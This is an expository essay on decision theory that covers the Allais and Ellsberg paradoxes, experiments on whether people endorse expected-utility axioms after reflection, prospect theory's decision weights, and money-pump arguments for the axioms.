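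The independence axiom was selected by 83 percent of subjects, and 75 percent of those went on to violate it, so about 62 percent of all subjects contradicted themselves. Of these, 34 percent changed their choices to fit the axiom, 16 percent gave up the axiom, and about half did neither.

Those who changed their choices outnumbered those who gave up the axiom by two to one, which favours Savage. In a 2019 version of the paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck wrote that "most axiom violations in our sample were mistakes". In the published abstract, they claim only that many people want to follow the axioms and revise their choices to do so. The later wording fits the figures for independence better, because only a third of the people who violated it treated their choice as the mistake.

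In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) also let people revise both their axioms and their choices, and separate the patterns of behaviour that have a clear interpretation from those that do not. A person who changes her choice to fit an axiom she keeps has presumably made a mistake by her own standards. Someone who leaves the two in conflict is much harder to interpret. Simon Varaine has reproduced Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis and repeated their experiment to see how much the results depend on which axiom is tested. A person may well regard a breach of dominance as a mistake and a breach of independence as a reasonable exception.

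### Explaining Ellsberg's bets more clearly

Roberts predicted in 1963 that violations of the kind Ellsberg described would disappear once people understood the bets. Rogers and Zhang (2023) tested something close to this in the laboratory. As Roberts had thought, their subjects misunderstood the problem, so their choices did not reflect preferences alone. But when Rogers and Zhang explained the problem further, choices moved towards those that theories of ambiguity aversion predict, whether or not those choices also fitted expected utility. They take this as evidence that people find such behaviour appealing as a norm.

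RealKM's *The Ellsberg Paradox and the ambiguity and complexity of decision-making* summarizes a separate study that used a more complicated version of the two urns. Participants who understood it poorly tended to choose at random. Among those who understood it well, more than two thirds still avoided the ambiguous option, and they took longer and wrote more about their reasons. They were also younger and better educated, so the comparison does not prove that understanding caused the difference, but confusion is an unlikely explanation for their choices.

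These results fit Ellsberg's claim about deliberate violators better than they fit Raiffa's experience with his students. But Raiffa gave his students an argument against the pattern, whereas an explanation of the urns gives people no reason to abandon it.

### What agreement with an axiom commits a person to

People may change their answers to please the experimenter, or refuse to change them out of stubbornness or laziness. The Osnabrück researchers found some evidence against the first worry. If people just did what the argument on the screen suggested, the two arguments should have had the same effect, but Savage's led a larger share of its readers to change their answers. In a related experiment at the same university, some subjects saw one argument and others saw both, and about as many people in each group changed their choices.

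Inertia is harder to rule out, because a person who gives the same answers twice may not have reflected on them. Mongin proposes using different problems in the second round, so that anyone who follows the same rule again has to work out what it implies. This would also show whether people who change their minds have learned the rule. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe an experiment on judging probabilities in which subjects gave the correct answers once they had been told them, but did not apply what they had learned to a new task.

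Whether people accept an axiom also depends on how it is worded. Few people object to independence as a general rule, since it sounds like common sense that an irrelevant possibility should not affect a choice. But agreeing with the rule does not commit someone to thinking that the 89 shared tickets in Allais's problem are irrelevant, because she may not have had such a case in mind. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects considered such cases only at the last stage, when they saw that their own choices conflicted with the axiom, so the 83 percent acceptance rate at the start is a poor measure of how many people accept independence on reflection.

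The way choices are presented can also favour one side. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* builds on Nielsen and Rehbeck's method to examine whether people are more willing to call a violation a mistake when the display makes clear which prizes go together, as Savage's table does, unlike a list of probabilities. If the display matters, there may be no neutral way to ask what a person thinks after reflection.

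A person may also persist in her choices because she never understood the argument. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, who called in 2010 for experiments of this kind, holds that a choice is rational for someone who is still comfortable with it after hearing the analysis. By that standard, someone who did not follow the explanation of independence and kept choosing A and D counts as rational. The standard seems too generous for judging whether people reject the axiom, since she has not considered it.

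### Whether the norm binds people who still violate it

In Osnabrück, 28 of the 60 people (47 percent) who first violated the sure-thing principle still violated it after reading the argument for it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, about two thirds of those who broke independence after selecting it did not change their choices to fit it. So roughly half to two thirds of violators persisted, but both experiments used lotteries with laboratory payments. Nobody knows how many would persist with the fortunes Allais had in mind, where certainty might matter more to people.

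If the axioms bind a person because she accepts them on reflection, they bind those who changed their choices but not those who understood independence and gave it up. An economist who tells someone in the second group that she has made a mistake needs another reason. The many people who left the conflict unresolved still accept the axiom, so they are inconsistent by their own standard, but they could become consistent by dropping it. Savage wanted people in this position to abandon or modify the principle, but only after thorough deliberation, and a few minutes in a laboratory hardly amount to that.

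Whether people accept the axioms after reflection matters to anyone who wants to correct their choices. Governments and firms sometimes steer people towards options they would supposedly choose if they made no errors, and defend this by saying that people would want the correction. That defence may work for the one-third of violators in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study who revised their choices, but it fails for those who understand the axiom and still prefer to break it.

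The psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks that evidence about whether people accept the axioms after reflection should not decide whether the axioms are normative. He argues that only philosophical debate can establish a normative theory, because a norm that follows people's judgements cannot be used to find biases in those judgements. Someone who takes this view can disregard the 28 people in Osnabrück, but also gives up Savage's reason for the axioms and then has to show people who understand independence and reject it what they stand to lose.

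## Normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories after prospect theory

Baron wanted to keep experiments out of the debate about norms, but the early experimenters on Allais's choices had asked people for their reasons, hoping to learn which rules a thoughtful person would endorse. Mongin dates the break with this approach to 1979, when Kahneman and Tversky published *Prospect Theory*. They used choices like Allais's only as evidence against expected utility as a description of behaviour, and most surveys of decision theory have presented the paradox that way since.

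### Allais's choices with smaller prizes

Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to imagine choosing between A and B, and then between C and D. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family had about 3,000 pounds a month to live on.

| Option | Chance of 2,500 | Chance of 2,400 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 33% | 66% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 34% | 66% |
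| D | 33% | 0 | 67% |

Kahneman and Tversky reported that 82 percent chose the sure prize (A) in the first problem, 83 percent chose the larger but less likely prize (D) in the second, and 61 percent chose both, which is the Allais pattern. Allais had explained this pattern by the prudence of someone offered a fortune, but here the sure prize was less than a month's income.

The three figures cannot all be right. If 18 percent chose B and 17 percent chose C, at least 65 percent must have chosen both A and D, not 61 percent. When Blavatskyy and colleagues tried to reconstruct the individual answers, they got minus three people choosing both B and C. They suspect a rounding or reporting error, and their overall results hardly change if they leave the study out. Mongin regards the 61 percent as less representative than the results of the other experiments of the 1970s, in most of which 27 to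 42 percent of subjects violated expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky had chosen their numbers skilfully to bring out the conflict.

### How decision weights explain the pattern

Prospect theory replaces probabilities with decision weights. It also measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually what a person has now, and counts a loss for more than a gain of the same size. All the prizes in Allais's choices are gains, so the theory has to explain the pattern through the decision weights.

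Let v(x) be the value of a prize and π(p) the weight of a chance p. If nothing has a value of 0, someone who prefers A to B has

v(2,400) > π(0.33) v(2,500) + π(0.66) v(2,400).

Subtracting the last term from both sides gives

[1 − π(0.66)] v(2,400) > π(0.33) v(2,500).

If she also prefers D to C, then

π(0.33) v(2,500) > π(0.34) v(2,400).

Together these imply that 1 − π(0.66) is greater than π(0.34), so the weights of a 34 percent and a 66 percent chance add up to less than 1. The probabilities themselves add up to exactly 1, so no utility function fits these choices under expected utility theory.

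In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published a formula for decision weights, fitted to people's choices. It gives a 33 percent chance a weight of 0.334, a 34 percent chance 0.339 and a 66 percent chance 0.509. On their value curve, if 2,400 pounds has a value of 100, 2,500 pounds has a value of 103.7.

| Option | Score with decision weights | Score with plain probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
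| B | 0.334 × 103.7 + 0.509 × 100 = 85.5 | 100.2 |
| C | 0.339 × 100 = 33.9 | 34.0 |
| D | 0.334 × 103.7 = 34.6 | 34.2 |

With decision weights she chooses A and D. With plain probabilities she would choose B and D, as expected utility allows.

This calculation uses the 1979 rule, which can favour a plainly worse option. The 1992 version removes that defect by weighting the chance of winning at least a given prize. B offers a 99 percent chance of winning something, which has a weight of 0.912, so its 2,400-pound prize has a weight of 0.912 − 0.334 = 0.578. B then scores 92.4, still below A, and the scores of C and D do not change.

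Allais had also said that certainty matters to people, but he offered this as a good reason for choosing A. Kahneman and Tversky treated it as a feature of how people respond to probabilities. We can't tell from the decision weights who is right, because someone who values certainty on reflection may have the same weights as someone who would reject her own choice if she saw the algebra.

### When the pattern disappears or reverses

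The accepted manuscript of the study by Blavatskyy and colleagues lists 83 experiments on the Allais pattern, with 9,152 pairs of choices. The published article lists two fewer experiments. In 38 of the 83, significantly more subjects violated expected utility by choosing A and D than by choosing B and C. In 17 the reverse was true, and in the other 28 neither violation was significantly more common. In most experiments, the majority of subjects made choices that fit expected utility.

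Several features of the design affect the result:

- Size of the prizes. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller put Allais's questions to a representative sample of the Dutch population. With imaginary millions, 34 percent chose A and D and 16 percent chose B and C. With small sums that the experimenters actually paid, the figures were 19 and 7 percent. Among 74 students who played for small real sums, 92 percent fitted the theory.
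- Presentation. The Allais pattern is about 13 percentage points more common when people see a list of probabilities than when they see a draw in stages or a count of tickets.
- Distance between the prizes. The pattern is more common when the middle prize is close to the top one, as 2,400 pounds is to 2,500.
- Division of the risk. Someone who moves from A to B in Allais's example gives up 11 chances in 100 of the middle prize and gets ten chances of the top prize and one of nothing. When experimenters divide the chances evenly, they often find the reversed pattern. In one such experiment with 155 subjects, 56 percent chose the equivalents of B and C, and 3 percent chose those of A and D.

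The effect of real payment is less clear. It lowers the rate of the Allais pattern by about ten percentage points on average, but this estimate is no longer statistically significant once Blavatskyy and colleagues account for similarities between experiments in the same article. The pattern can also still occur with real payment. In a 1991 experiment by Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, 36 percent of 160 subjects chose A and D for prizes worth up to about 26 dollars, and 9 percent chose B and C.

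MacCrimmon and Larsson concluded in 1979 that violations depend on the relative sizes of the prizes, not their absolute sizes. Their sample was small, so the larger body of evidence deserves more trust on this point.

Blavatskyy and colleagues call the paradox a fragile finding and warn against building theories on the assumption that it appears everywhere. But their results do not show that expected utility describes people's choices accurately, because people who show the reversed pattern, choosing B and C, violate it too. That pattern is also a problem for prospect theory, since with evenly divided chances it would require the weights of two complementary chances to add up to more than 1. The Allais pattern is most likely with very large prizes, the case Allais had in mind, and Blavatskyy and colleagues accept that people who face such stakes in real life would be more likely to show it.

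Some apparent violations of expected utility may also be careless errors. In the common ratio example, people choose between 50 dollars for certain and an even chance of 120, and then between a 2 percent chance of 50 dollars and a 1 percent chance of 120. Suppose a woman maximizes expected utility and prefers the 50 dollars in both choices, but sometimes picks the wrong option by mistake. The difference in expected utility is only a fiftieth as large in the second choice, so she makes more mistakes there. If she picks the 50 dollars 90 percent of the time in the first choice and 52 percent in the second, she will show the common ratio pattern in 0.90 × 0.48, or 43 percent, of cases and the opposite pattern in only 0.10 × 0.52, or 5 percent. An experimenter who compares these two rates could mistake her errors for a systematic preference.

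The economist Christina McGranaghan and colleagues raised this problem, asked people to value the options instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuation tests are also biased. They propose a stricter test on pairs of choices, prove that it is unbiased under the common models of random error, and use it to find that the effect is still highly prevalent in existing data. Errors of the kind described above also cannot account for Kahneman and Tversky's result. They can shrink a majority towards one half but cannot reverse it, so they would not lead 83 percent of people to choose D if most preferred C.

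### The claim that no theory can be both normative and descriptive

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman gave a general reason to separate normative from descriptive theory. They relied on two rules that hardly anyone disputes. Invariance requires that two descriptions of the same options lead to the same preference. Dominance, which Allais also accepted, forbids choosing a plainly worse option.

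In one of their experiments, a person draws a coloured marble from a box and wins or loses the dollar amount shown for its colour.

| Lottery | White (90%) | Red (6%) | Green (1%) | Blue (1%) | Yellow (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | +45 | +30 | −15 | −15 |
| X | 0 | +45 | +45 | −10 | −15 |

X is never worse than W and sometimes better, and all 88 subjects chose it. Another group saw the same two lotteries with equal payoffs merged under one colour:

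- Y gives a 6 percent chance of winning 45 dollars, 1 percent of winning 30 and 3 percent of losing 15.
- Z gives a 7 percent chance of winning 45 dollars, 1 percent of losing 10 and 2 percent of losing 15.

Y is the same lottery as W, and Z is the same as X. Yet 58 percent of the 124 subjects in this group chose Y.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people follow the rules of dominance and invariance when they can easily see how to apply them, and often break them otherwise. An accurate descriptive theory must allow violations that an adequate normative theory must forbid, so they argued that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate".

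Tversky and Kahneman's "Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions" (1986) concludes that no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate, because people often violate dominance and invariance, two rules that a normative theory must include. This conclusion follows only if the theory has to describe every choice. The paper also reports that people generally obey the two rules when they can easily see that the rules apply, so one theory might still be both adequate and accurate for those choices.

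The argument also does not support the independence axiom. Tversky and Kahneman noted that many theorists had challenged that axiom as a norm, whereas everyone accepted invariance. Someone persuaded by the marbles example can therefore still agree with Allais that a rational person may choose A and D. The two positions are compatible, because the 1992 version of prospect theory satisfies dominance and allows that choice.

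Psychologists nevertheless mostly kept expected utility as the norm. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) wrote that the study of decisions "addresses both normative and descriptive questions", but their own contribution was descriptive. In 1979 they had suggested that a person whose decision weights led her into inconsistency would normally want to correct it if she noticed. This division of labour was convenient because psychologists needed a standard for measuring biases, and they could take expected utility from economists without having to defend the independence axiom.

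### Economists and the normative turn

Economists who could no longer defend expected utility theory as a description had a reason to accept the division between normative and descriptive theories. Hands (2012), in *Normative Rational Choice Theory*, describes a "normative turn", in which most economists stopped regarding rational choice theory as an adequate description of economic activity. He thinks rational choice theory is better understood as normative and prescriptive. He also tries to separate the word "normative" from the ethical meaning economists often give it. The claim that someone ought to have consistent preferences is about rationality, and consistent preferences can still be immoral.

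The turn Hands describes differs from the normative retreat that historians attribute to Savage's generation, because it responds to decades of later evidence. It is also incomplete, since economists who still use the expected utility formula to model saving or insurance must think that it describes people at least roughly, or that it predicts well on the "as if" reading.

Social scientists have argued over whether the assumption of rationality describes the processes that cause people's actions or is only a device for making predictions. In *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, Tiefensee argues that it is a normative claim instead. A social scientist who agrees still has to explain why people's behaviour would resemble what they ought to do. The answer that people are usually rational is an empirical claim, and Kahneman and Tversky's experiments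 bear on it.

### Three kinds of theory applied to one decision

A person may accept a norm and be unable to follow it. David Bell, a colleague of Raiffa's at the Harvard Business School, joined Raiffa and Tversky in editing *Decision Making: Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions* (1988), which made a third kind of theory standard. They judged each kind by a different test:

- A descriptive theory has to match the choices people make.
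- A normative theory has to be an acceptable idealization of rational choice.
- A prescriptive theory has to help real people make better decisions.

In 1982, Barbara McNeil, Tversky and colleagues published an experiment with a decision to which all three kinds of theory apply. They asked people to imagine having lung cancer and choose between two treatments, using these figures for 100 patients.

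| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Among people who read the figures as numbers of survivors, 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of those who read the same figures as numbers of deaths. A descriptive theorist might explain this by saying that the difference between no deaths and ten deaths during treatment seems larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. The theorist can test this explanation by predicting what another group will choose.

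In normative theory, the wording should make no difference, and the answer depends on how the patient values the possible outcomes. Suppose she gives a utility of 0 to dying during treatment, 10 to dying within the first year, 40 to dying between one and five years and 100 to living longer. Of every 100 patients who have surgery, 10, 22, 34 and 34 have these respective outcomes, so the expected utility of surgery is 49.8. For radiation the figures are 0, 23, 55 and 22, and the expected utility is 46.3, so she should choose surgery. If she has a special reason to want the next few years and raises the utility of dying between one and five years to 60, radiation has the higher expected utility, at 57.3 compared with 56.6 for surgery.

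**Prescription.** Few patients could state these utilities, and a frightened one may not want to try. A doctor can show her both the number of survivors and the number of deaths, ask which milestones matter most to her, and check whether her answer changes when he rewords the question. This procedure is worth using if it helps patients understand their choice better and regret that choice less, even if nobody calculates an expected utility.

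The prescriptive approach can also draw on the descriptive one. Doctors sometimes measure how bad an illness is by asking a patient to imagine a treatment that either restores full health or kills her. Suppose she finds living with the illness as good as a 90 percent chance of full health and a 10 percent chance of death. Under expected utility, the illness has a utility of 0.9 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed using prospect theory to correct such answers. If she weights probabilities in the typical way and counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the corrected utility is about 0.65. The doctor then uses this figure in an ordinary expected utility calculation.

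### The rational agent inside the erring person

The correction assumes that 0.65 is what the patient really thinks of the illness, and that her decision weights and fear of loss distorted her answer. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this kind of reasoning in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that many behavioural economists treat departures from standard theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have had without them. These economists implicitly picture a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

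Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden saw no psychological evidence for such an inner agent. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. With perfect attention, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control, he would know everything about the cake and the fruit, but he might still want whichever one he saw first. These abilities would not guarantee that he has one true preference that does not depend on the display.

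The same objection applies to Allais's choices. A person may still choose A and D after we correct her arithmetical slips and misunderstandings, because certainty matters to her. An economist who says that her purified preferences would obey independence is assuming the principle in dispute. Independence may still be correct, but the economist needs a separate argument for it.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. If a woman buys a car because she misread the price, we can say what she would have preferred had she read it correctly. This reply is good when the error is clear, but weaker for the patient who said 90 percent, because she did not misread anything. Someone has to decide whether her strong dislike of losing what she has is a mistake or part of what she values. The doctor could show her both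 figures and what each implies for her treatment, and then ask her.

### What could count against the norm

Once psychologists treat every violation of expected utility theory as a finding about people, no choice can count as evidence against the theory as a norm. A normative theory that nobody can test against people's choices may be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing.

Defenders of the independence axiom can answer, as Savage did, that nobody revises logic because people make logical mistakes. But people who follow a proof in logic change their answers, whereas many who hear the argument for independence do not. The comparison with logic therefore supports the axiom only if there is some other reason to obey it, such as an argument that people who break it expose themselves to a sure loss.

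Mongin would restore the check by treating the rules that reflective subjects endorse, as in Eli's test, as evidence for or against the norm itself. He expects this to shock philosophers who strictly separate facts from values, but replies that the experiments of the 1970s show it can be done. Those experiments had small samples, so they give his claim only modest support. An experimenter must also decide in advance what makes a subject rational, and the experiment cannot test independence if that definition already requires obeying it.

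Prescriptive theory has its own test, which is whether it helps people make decisions. For example, a doctor who uses it to question patients about a treatment can check whether they understand more and regret less afterwards. If they do badly, the doctor cannot easily tell whether the fault lies in the axioms or in how the questions were asked.

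## Sure losses and broken plans as reasons to obey the axioms

Someone who has thought about independence and rejects it can ignore Savage's reason for obeying it. Other defenders of expected utility argue that a trader could offer her a series of exchanges, known as a money pump, that leaves her certainly worse off than if she had refused them all, even though she would welcome each one. If the argument works, it gives her a reason to obey the axioms as long as she prefers more money to less, whether or not she finds them attractive and however many people in an experiment do.

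The simplest pump exploits preferences that run in a circle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a job candidate in 1955 who holds a contract as a full professor at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because of the pay. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate professorship, because of the prestige. A dean charges her $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges she holds the contract she started with and has lost $60.

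Allais could accept this argument, since he required a rational man to rank his options, but he would have denied that a similar trap exists for someone who chooses A and D.

### Yudkowsky's switch

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, described such a trap in an essay now on the site Read the Sequences. He changed Allais's numbers to simplify the arithmetic. The first choice is between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The second is between a 34 percent chance of $24,000 and a 33 percent chance of $27,000. Most people prefer the certain sum in the first choice and the chance at $27,000 in the second.

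Each option in the second choice gives a 34 percent chance of getting the corresponding option in the first. This is therefore a common ratio problem, and no utility function fits the majority's preferences.

Yudkowsky turns the two choices into a game:

1. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and she gets nothing.
2. Otherwise, at 12:05, he looks at a switch. If it is set to A, he pays her $24,000. If it is set to B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays her $27,000 unless it shows 34.

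The switch starts at A. Before noon, A gives her a 34 percent chance of $24,000 and B gives her a 33 percent chance of $27,000, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The die shows 12. A now gives her $24,000 for certain, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She is back at the setting she started with, two cents poorer. If the die had shown more than 34, she would have won nothing and lost one penny, so in either case she would have done better to leave the switch alone.

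A real trader would not run this game, because it would cost him $8,160 on average and earn him less than a cent and a half. The fees could be larger if her preferences were stronger, but the argument does not depend on their size. Gustafsson says he is defending money-pump arguments, not money pumps as a way of making money. Evidence that people stop traders from pumping them repeatedly does not worry him, because someone who changes her preferences to stop losing money seems to have learned the lesson.

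Yudkowsky gives little weight to the feeling that certainty is worth something. He thinks intuitions directly reveal only how human minds work, and he treats the lost pennies as better evidence about rationality.

### What the pump assumes

The woman loses her two cents only if three things are true of her:

- Once the die has come up 12, she ignores the 66 chances in 100 of getting nothing that she has just escaped. She compares $24,000 with the 33/34 gamble as if someone had only now offered them to her.
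- Before noon, she does not foresee that she will pay to undo the change she is paying for.
- She cannot make a plan to leave the switch at B and keep to it.

She also accepts the reduction of compound lotteries, since before noon she treats two rolls of a die as a single 33 percent chance.

In decision theory, consequentialism means ignoring the rest of the game when making a choice. A person is dynamically consistent if her preferences when the time comes agree with the plans she made. In the 1980s the economist Peter Hammond showed that, roughly speaking, anyone who satisfies both conditions maximizes expected utility. Samuelson's two-stage argument for independence had relied on both without stating them. Someone who wants to keep the Allais pattern therefore has to give up one of the two conditions.

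### Seeing the trap coming

Suppose the woman knows the whole game in advance. She sees that if the die lands on 34 or less she will want the switch at A, so paying a penny to move it to B would be a waste. She doesn't pay, so she loses nothing.

Foresight also protects the job candidate from the dean's three offers, but the dean can change the order. He first asks for 20 dollars to let her keep her full professorship and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship, and if she refuses that, the assistant one. She knows she would accept the assistant professorship at the end, so she would accept the associate one before it. Her first choice is therefore between the associate professorship and the full one less 20 dollars. She pays, although she could have kept her full professorship for free by refusing every offer. This version, from *Money-Pump Arguments*,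 ends as soon as she pays, so it does not depend on how she would behave after an irrational choice.

Gustafsson's pump for violations of independence works the same way. In Yudkowsky's game, the trader would start with the switch at B and offer, before noon, to lock it there for a dollar. The woman foresees that without the lock she will move the switch to A if the die lands on 34 or less. So she is choosing between a 34 percent chance of $24,000 and a 33 percent chance of $27,000, minus the dollar for the lock. She prefers the second and buys the lock. If she had refused the lock and left the switch at B, she would have had the same gamble without paying.

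Trapping people who make Allais's original choices or Ellsberg's takes a more elaborate scheme, because those choices do not show which option a person would prefer if the shared part of the bets were removed. Gustafsson adapts Raiffa's coin for this purpose. Suppose a woman with the Ellsberg pattern holds a ticket that gives her a bet on black if a coin lands heads and a bet on red or yellow if it lands tails. After the toss, a trader will offer her an exchange for two dollars. If the coin lands heads, she can swap black for red, and if it lands tails, she can swap red or yellow for black or yellow. Before the toss, he offers to go away for one dollar.

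She knows that she would accept either exchange. That would leave her two dollars poorer, with an even chance of 100 dollars whichever ball comes out. If she pays him to go away, she has the same chance and is only one dollar poorer, so she pays. She is then a dollar poorer in every case than if she had refused all his offers. For Allais's choices, the coin gives her C or B, and the exchanges would give her D or A. Either way, she has a 5 percent chance of 500 million francs, a 50 percent chance of 100 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing.

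This argument improves on Raiffa's of 1961 by showing that the woman ends up paying for something she already had. Raiffa concluded that she ought to be indifferent between two mixtures, but his premises were her only reason to agree.

Gustafsson constructs money pumps for transitivity and for completeness, the axiom at issue in some arguments about AI, but he does not find a true pump for continuity. Someone violates continuity if, for example, she would never risk sudden death to have two candy bars instead of one. She would pay a fixed amount to remove any risk of death, however small, so a trader could charge her for removing a risk that will almost certainly never matter. Gustafsson calls this arbitrarily close to pure exploitation, but many people would call it prudence. Anyone who agrees with them can reject continuity without being open to a standard money pump.

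### Whether risks already borne still count

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the assumption that the woman should ignore what might have happened. He argues that a risk a person has run and survived is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant. At 12:04 she should still see herself as someone who entered a game with a 66 percent chance of winning nothing. Within that game, the two settings still offer a 34 percent chance of $24,000 and a 33 percent chance of $27,000, so she still prefers B and does not pay the trader a second penny. Ellsberg's statistician with the envelopes reasons similarly when he refuses to pay ten cents to exchange the bet a coin has given him.

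Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either. Abigail wins the toss. If the mother ignored the toss, she would face her original choice and want to toss again. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, and nobody thinks her irrational for it.

Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it as a favour, so the mother is not taking the lost possibility into account for its own sake. This seems right about the mother, but Machina still needs a reason why the 66 losing numbers matter to the woman at the switch, since nobody in her case has been treated fairly or unfairly.

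If, at 12:04, someone simply offers a second woman with the same preferences a choice between $24,000 and the 33/34 gamble, she takes the certain sum, while Machina's woman takes the gamble. They have the same money, the same prizes and the same chances. Allais said that certainty is valuable to a prudent person, but both women can now have it, so his reason does not explain why only one should take it. Machina also needs to say how far back a person should look. If every risk his woman has ever survived counts, her choice at the switch depends on her whole past, much as Savage's theory in principle made each decision part of a plan for a whole life.

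### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in the 1980s that a rational person can be resolute. Such a person adopts the plan she likes best and carries it out, even though she would choose differently if she had not adopted it. A resolute woman decides before noon to have the switch at B and leaves it there. She gets the 33 percent gamble without paying, whereas a woman who merely foresees her change of mind has to buy a lock or settle for the gamble she likes less. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how a resolute person might stick to her plan and objects to each.

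| How she keeps to the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| She acts against her preference at the time | Choosing what one disprefers, all things considered, is irrational |
| She changes her preferences to fit the plan | If she has to change her preferences to escape, the original ones were faulty |
| She becomes unable to depart from the plan | A plan does not remove the ability to depart from it, and a device that did would be an extra option, like the lock |
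| She has a higher-order preference for being steadfast | Her overall preferences should already include it |
| She counts having kept to the plan as part of the outcome | Once her reasons for the plan have lapsed, she has no reason to care about it |
| She keeps to the plan unless she prefers to depart from it | At 12:04 she does prefer to depart from it |

Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's preference is the most important, because the others partly rest on it. He holds that a person should always choose by her current preferences among the options still open. David Gauthier had argued that she has a reason to follow her plan, since following it is better for her than what she would have faced without it. Gustafsson replies that this comparison mattered when she adopted the plan but no longer matters at 12:04, when the alternative to following it is $24,000 for certain.

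Neither side can settle this by counting money. In the coin trap, a resolute woman does better than one who pays the trader, however the coin lands and whichever ball is drawn. Gustafsson can agree and say that her preferences would then conflict with her interests, so she should change her preferences. McClennen can reply that she doesn't need to, as long as she can keep to a plan. They disagree about whether a person judges an act by the plan it belongs to or only by its future consequences.

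### Counting what it is like to have refused a sure gain

A person can also avoid violating the axioms by redescribing the outcomes, so that winning nothing after refusing $24,000 is worse than simply winning nothing. Suppose $24,000 has a utility of 24, $27,000 has 24.8, and nothing has 0. She then prefers a 33 percent chance of $27,000 to a 34 percent chance of $24,000, because its expected utility is 8.184 rather than 8.16. She should also prefer a 33/34 chance of $27,000 to a certain $24,000, because its expected utility is 24.07 rather than 24. But if winning nothing after refusing the certain $24,000 has a utility of −5, the 33/34 gamble has an expected utility of only 23.92. She can now choose the certain $24,000 in the first choice and the chance of $27,000 in the second while maximizing expected utility.

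She no longer pays the pump for nothing. In Yudkowsky's game, moving the switch to B would carry a 1 percent chance of blaming herself, which lowers the value of that move to 8.134, so she leaves the switch at A. She would still pay a dollar to lock it at B, but the lock now protects her from blaming herself for refusing money, because she would have had no chance to take it.

The drawback is that if a person may redescribe outcomes whenever it suits her, even the dean's candidate is consistent, because she can add "when I could have kept the full professorship" to the description of a contract. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks it is irrational to care about lost opportunities for their own sake, since they are sunk costs. To apply his rule, he needs a view about what a rational person may care about,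 and the axioms do not include one. The philosopher John Broome had argued that without a restriction like this the requirements of rationality would have no force.

The rule still allows a person to count the harm of lying awake for a month, if she knows she would do so after losing $24,000. Lying awake is bad in itself, like a headache. She can test whether this is her reason by asking what she would choose if she could take a pill that made her forget the offer. If she would still choose the certain sum, regret does not explain her choice, and she needs another defence.

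### Unwanted information about the urn

The same difficulties arise for Ellsberg's choices. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler published axioms for the maxmin rule, under which a person considers a set of probability distributions and values each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them. It is the same as Ellsberg's rule for someone with no confidence in her best estimate. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept independence only for mixtures with an option that pays the same in every state, and added an axiom that a person never dislikes hedging.

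In the three-colour urn, where 100 dollars had a utility of 6, the maxmin rule values each bet at its lowest expected utility, which is 4 for black or yellow and 2 for red or yellow. A woman who holds the bet on red or yellow therefore pays a dollar to exchange it for black or yellow. Someone then draws the ball and tells her truthfully that it is not yellow.

Her bet is now a bet on black, and she could exchange it for a bet on red. If all 60 uncertain balls are black, red has a chance of one third, so a bet on red is worth at least 2. If none of them are black, a bet on black is worth 0. She therefore pays another dollar to change back. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have paid 100 dollars and she would have lost only the first dollar. As with the switch, she does worse in every case than if she had done nothing.

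If she foresees this, she would pay not to hear about the ball. With the information and a chance to change her bet, she would end up betting on red or yellow, which she values at 2, while without it she keeps a bet she values at 4. Alternatively, she can keep her bet on black after hearing that the ball is not yellow, because of what the bet would have paid if the ball had been yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must accept an aversion to information or a sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, and that most economists would consider either absurd. They add that the sets of distributions in theories of ambiguity aversion are hardly beliefs in the usual sense, since there is no useful way to update them.

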